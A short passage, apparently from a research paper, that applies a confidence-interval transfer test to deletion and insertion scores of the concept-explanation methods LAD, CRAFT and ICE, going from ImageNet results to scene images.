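The published averages are enough to try the rule if one assumes a standard deviation between classes. At 0.15, the interval for LAD's change in C-Del runs from −0.042 to −0.002, which counts as transfer. At 0.25, the figure for CRAFT on MobileNetV3-Large, it runs from −0.056 to +0.012, and the test is undecided. CRAFT's fall of 0.050 in C-Ins is undecided at both values. ICE's C-Del fails at both because it rose by clearly more than the tolerance. Failure is the right result even though the score improved, because anyone relying on the ImageNet figure would have misjudged the score on scenes.
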